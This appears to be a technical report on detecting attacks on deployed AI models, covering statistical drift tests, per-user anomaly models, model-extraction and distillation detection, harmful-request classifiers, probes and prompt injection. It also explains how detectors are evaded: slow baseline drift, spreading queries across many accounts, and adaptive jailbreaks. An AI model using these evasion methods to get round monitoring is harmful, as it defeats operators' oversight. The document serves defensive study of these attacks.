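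MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If the two groups come from the same distribution, items are about as similar across the groups as within them, and MMD² is near zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but only 0.4 between them. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. To test whether this difference is due to chance, a program can shuffle the items between the two groups a thousand times and calculate MMD² after each shuffle. If only five shuffles give 0.4 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

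An operator of a language model would first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compare the embeddings. A high MMD shows that the prompts have changed but not how, so someone still has to read a sample of them.

### Adding up small excesses

Suppose a server averages 20 failed requests a minute. An alarm set three standard deviations above that average is a reasonable way to catch a sudden burst. If the failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so the limit is 20 + 3√20, or about 33.4. A steady count of 32 would never set off the alarm, even though failures have risen by 60%.

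The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method for detecting small changes that persist. After each minute *t*, it updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the new count, *m* is the normal mean, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Counts below *m* + *k* reduce the total, but it can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later problem. With *m* = 20 and *k* = 5, each minute with 32 failures adds 7. If the total starts at zero and the alarm threshold is 40, the alarm comes in the sixth such minute in a row, when the total reaches 42.

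A constant count of 32 makes the three-standard-deviation limit look worse than it is. Real counts fluctuate, and if their mean rose to 32, more than a third of individual minutes would exceed 33.4, so the limit would also catch the change quickly. But it would raise many more false alarms than the cumulative sum. Poisson counts at their normal mean exceed the limit in about 0.27% of minutes, or roughly once every six hours, while false alarms from the cumulative sum would be more than fifty years apart on average. Lowering the cumulative sum's threshold to 20 would cut the delay to three minutes and still keep false alarms at least three days apart.

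Those intervals are optimistic because failures often come in clusters, for example when one broken client retries a request hundreds of times. Before relying on any threshold, an operator should replay several weeks of real counts to see how often that threshold would have raised an alarm.

The allowance *k* also limits how small a change the detector can reliably catch. An attacker who keeps the mean at 24 failures a minute stays below *m* + *k* = 25, so the total does not tend to grow. Catching smaller changes requires a smaller *k* and, to keep false alarms rare, a higher threshold, so the delay grows quickly as the change gets smaller. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to watch language-model providers whose accuracy may fall after they have passed an initial check. Its delay grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the fall in accuracy, so detecting a fall of five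 percentage points takes about four times as many answers as detecting a fall of ten.

Operators can also add up an anomaly score instead of a raw count. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies a CUSUM within a single prompt to look for text that an attacker has added to make a language model ignore its safety training. The signal is the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, and the baseline is calculated from the operator's fixed instructions to the model, using the median and MAD. When the alarm goes off, the method also estimates where the added text begins.

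Scoring each token well can matter more than accumulating the scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) covers detecting the point in an answer at which a language model starts making things up. A CUSUM with a poorly fitting statistical model took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, while a better score for each token, without accumulation, took 18. Accumulation accounted for only about a quarter of the gain over a simpler linear detector.

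The method also works for a model's accuracy, if the right answers eventually become known. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies a CUSUM to calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, events that a model gives a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. This check needs no access to the model's internals. For a fraud model, though, it may take weeks to learn that a transaction was fraudulent, when a customer disputes the charge.

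### Morpheus: a model for every user

Morpheus is NVIDIA's framework for building security software that runs on GPUs. One of its ready-made workflows, digital fingerprinting, trains a separate autoencoder for each user of an organisation's computer systems. Bartley Richardson, who leads the work, explains in NVIDIA's *Fresh AI on Security* that "we need to look for when Bartley is not acting like Bartley". The workflow is meant to catch an intruder who uses a stolen password to do things that the account is allowed to do but its owner never does.

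Digital fingerprinting usually monitors accounts and machines, not AI models. NVIDIA's *Digital Fingerprinting (DFP)* describes examples that read logs from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from Duo, a login-verification product. The signals include the browser, the city and the reason for any failed login. The workflow also calculates some signals, such as how many log entries a user has produced that day and how many new cities are in them.

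Morpheus first trains a generic model on all users' logs, then trains a model for each user. It discards any individual model based on fewer than 300 log entries, according to NVIDIA's *Digital Fingerprinting (DFP) Reference*. Users without their own model get the generic one. An organisation with 10,000 users would initially need 10,000 models, according to NVIDIA's *Safeguarding Networks and Assets with Digital Fingerprinting*. A running detector may take up to ten minutes to pick up a newly trained model.

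For each new log entry, the autoencoder tries to reproduce every signal. Morpheus converts each signal's reconstruction error into a z-score and averages the absolute values. By default, it reports the entry as anomalous if the average is 2.0 or more.

That average can hide a serious anomaly in one signal. Suppose one of an entry's ten signals has a z-score of 10 and the other nine have 0.5. The average is 1.45, so Morpheus does not report the entry. Morpheus also calculates the highest z-score, and an operator worried about this case could filter on that instead, but would get more false alarms.

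An operator could monitor an AI model's clients by feeding the gateway's log to Morpheus. The workflow accepts any data source with a timestamp, a set of signals and a field that identifies whose behavior to model. NVIDIA lists a client's IP address as one possible identifier, and an access key's ID would also work. The signals could include prompt length, the number of inputs per request, the error code and the number of requests so far that day. A client that had always sent 50 short prompts during office hours would stand out if it began sending thousands at night.

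This would work better for some clients than for others. If a company serves thousands of customers through one access key, their combined behaviour may be so varied that almost nothing looks unusual. A new account has no history, so the detector has to use the generic model for it, and an attacker can keep opening new accounts to avoid building up a history.

There is little public evidence on how well digital fingerprinting detects real intrusions. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Anomaly Detection in Linux Audit Logs with AI* claims that the workflow produces fewer false positives than rule-based tools, but gives no detection or false-positive rates. It reports training a model on a month of one server's logs, 100 million lines, in eight minutes, and claims that Morpheus can process data up to 600 times faster than servers without GPUs. For live use, it gives a figure of 100,000 lines in about 120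 seconds, which is about twenty times the average rate at which that server produced logs. NVIDIA's *Digital Fingerprinting* describes an earlier example of the workflow as for reference only, not production use.

NVIDIA's *Applying Autoencoder-Based GNNs for High-Throughput Network Anomaly Detection in NetFlow Data* does report detection rates for another Morpheus detector, which looks for attacks in records of network connections. The company says this detector beats an earlier system, Anomal-E, on both true-positive and false-positive rates, but its own table supports that for only one of the four datasets. On another, the true-positive rate rises from 79% to 98%, but the false-positive rate also rises from 0.2% to 2%. On the remaining two, the new detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The false-positive rate falls from 29% to 15% on one, while the true-positive rate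 falls from 88% to 87%. On the other, the false-positive rate falls from 60% to 2%, while the true-positive rate falls from 46% to 40%. The trade-offs on these three datasets may well be worthwhile.

### TERMon: a check on every inference

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) is designed to monitor the model itself on edge devices, such as cameras and satellites, that run a small model locally instead of sending data to a server. An attacker near such a device may be able to flip bits in its memory and change the model's weights. The altered model still returns well-formed and often confident answers.

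For every inference, TERMon checks eight numbers:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- the mean of the first layer's outputs, and the share of them that are zero
- the largest output of a later layer
- the highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of all the probabilities.

The baseline is a range for each number, learned separately for each class the model can predict. If the model identifies an image as a ship, TERMon compares the eight numbers with those from earlier images identified as ships. It flags the inference if any number falls outside its range. Sateesan and Dushku allowed a total false-positive rate of 1% and divided it equally between both ends of all eight ranges, so each end excludes the most extreme 0.0625% of normal values.

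To catch persistent faults, TERMon raises an alarm when at least two of the last three inferences have flags. If each inference has an independent probability *p* of receiving a flag, the probability of an alarm in a given group of three is

*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The first term is the probability of exactly two flags, and the second is the probability of three. *P* is about 0.03% when *p* is 1.03%, the rate Sateesan and Dushku measured on normal inputs, and about 74% when *p* is 66.5%.

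They tested TERMon on a small image classifier with 84% accuracy. For the memory faults, they flipped between 1 and 500 random bits in the model's weights, using three random sequences for each of two number formats. They also gave the model photographs of house numbers, which it had never trained on, and images with added fog, noise and other distortions. They made adversarial examples with two standard methods, one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD, and counted only the images that fooled the model.

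| Condition | Inferences flagged |
|---|---|
| Normal images, intact model | 1.03% |
| Bit flips that left accuracy unchanged (32-bit weights) | 1.0–1.1% |
| Bit flips that cut accuracy by 50 to 74 percentage points (32-bit weights) | 66.5–100%, mean 88.1% |
| Bit flips that cut accuracy by 74 points (8-bit weights) | 100% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 13.6% |
| Images with the most severe contrast distortion | 76.2% |
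| Successful PGD examples | 16.1% |
| Successful FGSM examples | 1.3% |

TERMon is good at detecting badly damaged models. Even in the weakest harmful case, Sateesan and Dushku calculate at least a 99% chance of an alarm within twelve inferences. TERMon ignores bit flips that do no harm, which suits a satellite where restoring the model takes a lot of resources. An operator who wants to detect any tampering should compare the weights with an approved copy.

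The tests covered a narrow range of damage. The 36 damaged models came from only six random sequences of bit flips, and in every case the flips either had almost no effect or removed at least half of the model's accuracy. An attacker who chose the bits carefully might cause subtler damage. In all the harmful 8-bit cases, the flips also produced invalid numbers among the weights, which a much simpler check could probably catch.

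TERMon is of little use against adversarial examples. It flags successful FGSM examples hardly more often than normal images, even though the attackers weren't trying to avoid it. The weakness appears to come from its signals, because a Mahalanobis distance calculated from the same eight numbers did no better on FGSM and worse on PGD. Adding 224 more measurements from inside the model raised the Mahalanobis detector's flagging rate on house numbers only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

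Two of the design lessons apply to detectors generally. First, combining signals can hide the most useful one. The standard deviation of the input alone caught 82.4% of the images with severe contrast distortion, while the Mahalanobis distance over all eight numbers caught 27.6%. Second, a detector can do well on an overall measure of quality and still miss most anomalies at a low false-positive rate. Output entropy caught only 2.8% of house-number photographs at a false-positive rate of 1%, even though it ranked a random one as more unusual than a random normal image about 84% of the time.

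The two-of-three rule is quick, but on a camera that classifies ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every few minutes. Requiring four flags in the last six inferences would reduce false alarms to one in about 9.2 million inferences, or one roughly every eleven days at the same speed. This rule would have a 93.6% chance of catching the weakest harmful case within twelve inferences. These figures assume that flags are independent, which they would not be if the camera pointed at the same odd scene for a minute.

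Sateesan and Dushku built the decision logic on an FPGA, a chip that designers can reconfigure for a particular task. The logic uses about 7% of the chip's logic cells and reaches a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds. That excludes the time to calculate the eight numbers, which the prototype computes on an ordinary processor. An inference server such as Triton could apply the same range checks in software, but the model would have to return its internal values as outputs, which most models don't do.

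### Why an anomaly is not yet an attack

An anomaly score measures how unusual an observation is, regardless of its cause. If a bank expands into a new country, its transactions will drift. If a client upgrades its software, its prompts may double in length overnight. An overheating GPU slows a model down much as a hostile workload does. An attack can also look completely normal, as the FGSM examples did to TERMon. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and because attacks are rare, most alarms may have harmless causes.

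The signal that triggered the alarm helps narrow down the explanation. A change in one client's requests points to that client, while slower responses for all clients suggest a shared cause such as the hardware.

### When the baseline is wrong

A model update can make a detector's baseline out of date. The new model's answers may be longer and its probabilities less extreme, and a detector with the old baseline will raise alarms until somebody retrains it or switches it off. Xie cites work on groups of AI agents, for which a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn and change. Operators should store each baseline with its model version and build a new one for each update. This can be quick for a simple signal; the latency predictor of Du and colleagues settled after about 1,000 samples, or a few minutes of traffic.

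A contaminated baseline is more dangerous because the detector raises no alarm. If an attack or fault was already under way when the detector learned what is normal, the detector treats it as normal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system may raise no alert for a slowdown that was there from the start. NVIDIA excluded anomalous data from the training set for its audit-log detector, but an operator can exclude only the anomalies someone has found. Using the median and MAD helps as long as well under half of the data are bad.

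Continual retraining keeps a baseline up to date but lets an attacker shift it gradually. Suppose a detector compares each client's daily requests with the average of the previous seven days and raises an alarm when they are 50% above it. A client that increases its requests by 5% a day never triggers the alarm, because it stays at most about 21% above that average. After sixty days, it will be sending almost nineteen times as many requests as at the start.

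A second, fixed baseline from the client's first week closes most of this gap, because the same growth would exceed it by 50% within about two weeks. But it will also raise an alarm for every honest customer whose business is growing, and the operator will have to approve a new baseline for each of them.

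## Which attacks show up in a model's requests and answers?

An operator can recognise some attacks from a single request. Others show up only in a long record of requests, from one client or many, so detecting them requires storing more data. For example, the operator can check a conversation for dangerous questions and then discard it, but needs a history of queries to detect model extraction and sometimes has to compare customers.

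### Copying a classifier

Researchers first worked on this problem with image classifiers. An attacker who wants to copy one often has only a few real images, so they make thousands of slightly altered versions, send them to the model and train a copy on the answers. Each image may look harmless, but the attacker controls how far the altered images lie from the originals, and this leaves a pattern in the distances between them. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) used that pattern to build what they believed was the first general detector for model extraction.

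PRADA examines one client at a time:

1. For each new image, find the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. To save memory, PRADA compares it with only a selection of the earlier images.
2. After collecting more than 100 distances, discard those more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Measure how well the rest fit a normal distribution. The measure, the Shapiro-Wilk statistic *W*, lies between 0 and 1, with values near 1 for a good fit.
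4. Raise an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold.

The method assumes that an honest client's distances are close to normally distributed, like those between random points in a bounded space. An attacker's altered images produce spikes at a few distances, which lower *W*.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.96. It caught two attacks within 130 queries and a third after 5,560, although the third was also a slow way to copy a model. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but also set off many alarms for a harmless client that sent a series of photographs of each sign, as a camera in an approaching car would. Juuti and colleagues excluded that client from the 0.1% false-positive rate they reported for the stricter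 threshold, and conceded that PRADA might not be reliable in every deployment.

### Refining an adversarial image

A stolen copy can also help an attacker make adversarial examples, because an image that fools the copy may fool the original. More commonly, the attacker starts with one image and repeatedly adjusts it based on the target model's answers. This usually takes thousands of queries, most of them tiny variations on the same image.

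*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argued for looking for this process in the query history instead of judging each image separately. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is a faster version that compares each query with stored queries from all clients, since an attacker whose account is banned can continue from another.

Blacklight compares short fingerprints of images because comparing whole images would be too slow. Li and colleagues estimated that checking one image against a million others would take 23 minutes. Blacklight first rounds the pixel values, which removes very small changes, and cuts the image into overlapping segments. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 segments of 20 values each. Blacklight then calculates a hash for each segment. A hash is a short number that is hard to turn back into the pixels. Blacklight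 keeps 50 of these hashes as the fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attack methods and four image-recognition tasks. It detected every attack, usually within two to six queries, though one method that starts from a picture of a different object took up to 40 queries on average to detect. Rejecting the flagged queries reduced the attackers' success rate to zero. Against the 2019 detector, which flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

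Low false-positive rates are easier to achieve when harmless images have little in common. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. But a fixed camera produces long runs of nearly identical pictures, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) warns that similarity-based detectors may flag stills from CCTV as malicious. PRADA showed the same weakness with the approaching car. Blacklight would therefore suit a website where people upload holiday photographs better than a car park's security system. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of similarity-based detectors and argues that a trade-off with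 false positives is fundamental to the approach.

Attackers who adapt to a detector have defeated many published designs, Blacklight included.

Query history helps detect adversarial examples only if the attacker develops them on the operator's model. If the attacker develops one on a copy, the operator receives only the finished image and has to recognise it from a single request. That can be very difficult, as TERMon's poor results on adversarial examples showed.

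### Anthropic's distillation disclosure

Language models are harder to protect from copying because questions useful for training a copy can look like ordinary ones. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), methods like PRADA work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail when an attacker imitates normal use.

The most detailed account of extraction from a commercial language model is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using answers from its Claude models to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

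| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What Anthropic says identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, and rewrites of politically sensitive material that censors would accept | Request metadata, which Anthropic traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
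| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, though DeepSeek attracted much of the attention, including in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

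An even split of 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts would be about 670 per account. A busy developer could send that many in a month, so a per-account volume limit might have caught very little. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted or how unevenly the exchanges were spread across the accounts.

Some of the signals that Anthropic describes were in the prompts, which arrived in huge numbers, followed repetitive templates and concentrated on a few valuable skills. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt isn't suspicious, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

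The other signals came from account records. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Without this evidence, Anthropic might have noticed unusual prompts but would have had much more trouble identifying who sent them, because the senders reached Claude through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

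Anthropic says it has since built classifiers for distillation traffic, including some that look for prompts designed to draw out step-by-step reasoning. It has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that distillers most often exploited, and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't confirm most of this. Anthropic published no logs, list of accounts or error rates for its detectors, so nobody else can tell how many of the 24,000 accounts might have belonged to ordinary customers. The link to named companies depends on metadata that only Anthropic and some of its partners hold. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the companies it accused are competitors and it cited the campaigns as support for export controls on advanced chips, which it already favoured. The account may still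 be true, and the detail about each campaign gives it some credibility.

Part of the dispute is about rules rather than facts. Anthropic acknowledges that companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It objects that the accused companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

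A watermark, which is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's answers, could provide stronger evidence. A model trained on those answers may pick up traces of the pattern, and *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites research showing that these traces are specific to the provider's secret key. An independent examiner with that key could test a suspect model after its release without seeing any customer records. This works only if the provider added the watermark before the copying began, and Anthropic's disclosure does not mention one.

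Other companies have made similar claims in less detail. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), but Tom's Hardware notes that American companies had not explained such accusations in detail before Anthropic did. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). That is fewer than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in the smallest of its three cases.

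Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *The Hacker News*, says that Anthropic named seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba. That would be more than nine times the total for all three companies in February.

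### Can the prompts alone reveal distillation?

Khilar, an independent researcher, tested a monitor that a provider could use if account records were no help. It summarises the topics of each account's prompts over a week and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic. It looks for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group is more distinctive than almost any group in earlier weeks.

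To test it, Khilar added artificial campaigns to WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none of which sent more prompts than a typical user. Khilar finalized the design using one part of the collection, then ran it once on 17 later weeks. It caught campaigns built from standard training datasets in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined each account separately caught essentially none in the earlier weeks. Looking at individual sessions, as Lee proposes, would probably also miss a campaign if each account behaved like an ordinary customer.

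*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses a simpler method, which compares a batch of recent prompts, from one account or the whole service, with a history of harmless ones. It does not try to find the accounts involved. In Khilar's development weeks, this method caught 60% of campaigns made from a set of mathematics questions, while one version of the group-based monitor caught 93%. The simpler method also raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, although Khilar had set its threshold to allow 1%.

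Ordinary users limit what any such monitor can do, because they also act in groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send one template from several accounts. Suppose that a harmless group behaving exactly like the attackers appears in a share *π* of weeks. If the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share *α* of weeks, it can detect the campaign with a probability of at most

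*α* / *π*.

With *α* at 1% and *π* at 20%, the monitor would catch the campaign in no more than 5% of weeks, however the monitor was designed. This is a problem for detecting distillation. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, an early version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

If the campaign does differ slightly from ordinary use, the provider is more likely to detect it the longer it runs. The best possible test needs about ln(1/*α*) / *D* weeks on average, where *D* measures how different a week with the campaign looks from one without it. For *α* = 1% and *D* = 0.5, that is about nine weeks. Halving *D* doubles the wait, and the attacker may have all the answers they need by then.

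The main weakness of Khilar's study is its high share of attackers. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 attackers on a service with 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms rare. But combining prompts with account records worked well. If the provider already knew 30% of the accounts in a campaign, the method found 96% to 100% of them, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold.

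Monitoring may also make copying less worthwhile. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each copying campaign. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. Khilar tested only one small model learning mathematics, so the improvement a large company would lose by evading detection could be quite different.

A provider can almost never identify distillation from a single prompt, and often can't from a single account's history. It has to compare accounts, preferably using payment and network records as well as prompts.

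### Classifiers trained on known threats

Misuse is different because the harm is often visible in the text. Anomaly scores detect it poorly because an unusual request can be harmless, such as one for a sonnet in Old Norse, and a harmful request can look ordinary, such as a short, polite one for help with a weapon. Providers therefore use classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

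Real examples of the worst requests are rare, so developers make their own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. A language model uses the rules to generate training examples, and the developers train one classifier on prompts and another on answers. If a new threat appears, they can add a rule, generate more examples and retrain. The classifiers may still miss a kind of harm that the rules leave out, which an anomaly detector might detect.

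The 2025 system increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, tried to reduce both figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

They made three changes. The first was to have one classifier read the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless without the question. This improved protection but cost 50% more than the previous setup.

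The second was to screen in two stages. A classifier that uses less compute checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a stronger one. Since the first stage only selects exchanges for the second to check, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The third was to replace the cheap classifier with an activation probe. Activations are the numbers that a language model calculates in its layers as it processes each token. The model produces them anyway, so checking them adds very little work. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. If **a** is the list of activations at one token, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is *z* = **w** · **a** + *b*, and the estimated probability of harm is

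*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of one of Google's open models needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

One odd token could easily set off such a simple formula, so the developers average *z* over 16 tokens during training. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2. The token scoring 8 would give a probability of harm above 99.9% on its own, but the average score is about −1.4, which gives about 20%. In live use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it takes less memory.

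In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. The final score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh a suspicious score from the probe. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

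### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by having red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five questions, it obtained answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
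|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The final system needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier.

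The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The system ran as a shadow deployment, so it did not affect the answers users received. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of them, so the system would have refused 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% of the 2025 system, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, and two-stage screening without a probe refused fewer requests than the final system. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so the refusal rate is not a false-positive rate.

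The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the earlier system's rate, they would have been expected to find about 3.7. Even with no improvement, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming attempts were independent. At the two-stage system's rate, the expected number is only 1.7, so finding one is almost no evidence of which of the two is safer.

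No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak (one method that worked on all eight questions) for the final system. Participants in the two-stage system's bounty programme didn't find one either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even if nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme, a more determined attacker might.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

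In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only the prompts, not the answers. Malicious requests are hard to identify because a criminal and a security engineer may ask nearly the same question about the same software flaw.

Long prompts caused another problem. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage. If 50 tokens in a 100,000-token prompt are harmful and score 5 while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.997, compared with −1 if no tokens were harmful. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks.

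Their preferred solution averages the scores in every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This probe missed only 3% of long attacks, although the researchers had trained it on short prompts. Training another design on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Using the highest score risks false alarms, because a long text has many chances to trigger one. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

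| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

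The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language model and does about as well on several tests, but it does much worse on rewritten attacks and on conversations that become harmful gradually. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two. They accept the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and send only the prompts in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. Anthropic's system also ends the check when the probe's score is low, but it sends everything that scores high to the second classifier.

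The two companies' results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's main figures come from live traffic and human red-teamers, while Google's come from fixed test sets about a different subject. Google's work has informed the probes the company now uses in public versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

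This approach requires access to the model's activations. A company that uses a model through another provider's API normally receives only the text, so it would need a separate classifier.

A detector can often recognize misuse from a single exchange, so misuse is the easiest of these attacks to stop before it does harm. The results for longer conversations show that the detector needs the whole conversation when each message is innocent by itself and the purpose emerges only over several turns. If the user spreads the work across several conversations, the detector may need the account's earlier ones too.

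### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is harder to define by its content. "Forward this invoice to the address below" is a normal instruction from a user, but the same sentence is an attack if it is hidden in a web page the user asked the model to summarise. The difference is who wrote it, and that information may be lost before the request reaches the server, because many applications combine their own instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one prompt.

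A detector on the server therefore needs the application to mark where each part came from. Alternatively, the application can scan each document before adding it to the prompt. A classifier trained on known injections can look for text that addresses the model and gives it orders, but it may flag a harmless security manual that quotes such text. Long documents present the same difficulty as long prompts did for Gemini, because one hidden sentence barely changes an average over thousands of tokens.

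The model's answer can be better evidence of an attack than the prompt. If a user asks for a summary and the model instead tries to send an email, the mismatch is suspicious however the attacker worded the instruction. An application can list the actions each task requires and block the rest, but this would not stop a false statement in the summary.

A single request can be enough to detect an injection if the detector has a record of where each part of the request came from. The account's history is much less useful than it is for detecting extraction, because the account usually belongs to the victim. The document's history may be more informative. If the model behaves strangely in several customers' sessions after reading the same web page, the operator should inspect that page.

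## How would an operator notice an attack on the server itself?

An attack on the server software makes it do something its developers didn't intend, such as read a private file or start another program. Most of the evidence is in the gateway, operating system and network records. If anyone on the internet can reach the server directly, there are no gateway records, and the operator may have only a list of unfamiliar addresses.

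### Servers open to the internet

Most published figures on exposed servers concern Ollama, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. It requires no login unless the operator adds a separate program to handle it.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and Censys, has the largest count, with 175,000 Ollama hosts found in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. SentinelLABS belongs to the security company SentinelOne, and Censys sells data from internet scans. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). A persistent core of 23,000 hosts generated most of the activity, so many of the others probably appeared only briefly, and the number online on a given day may have been far below 175,000. Nearly half the hosts let the model call tools, so a stranger might be able to run code or reach other systems through it.

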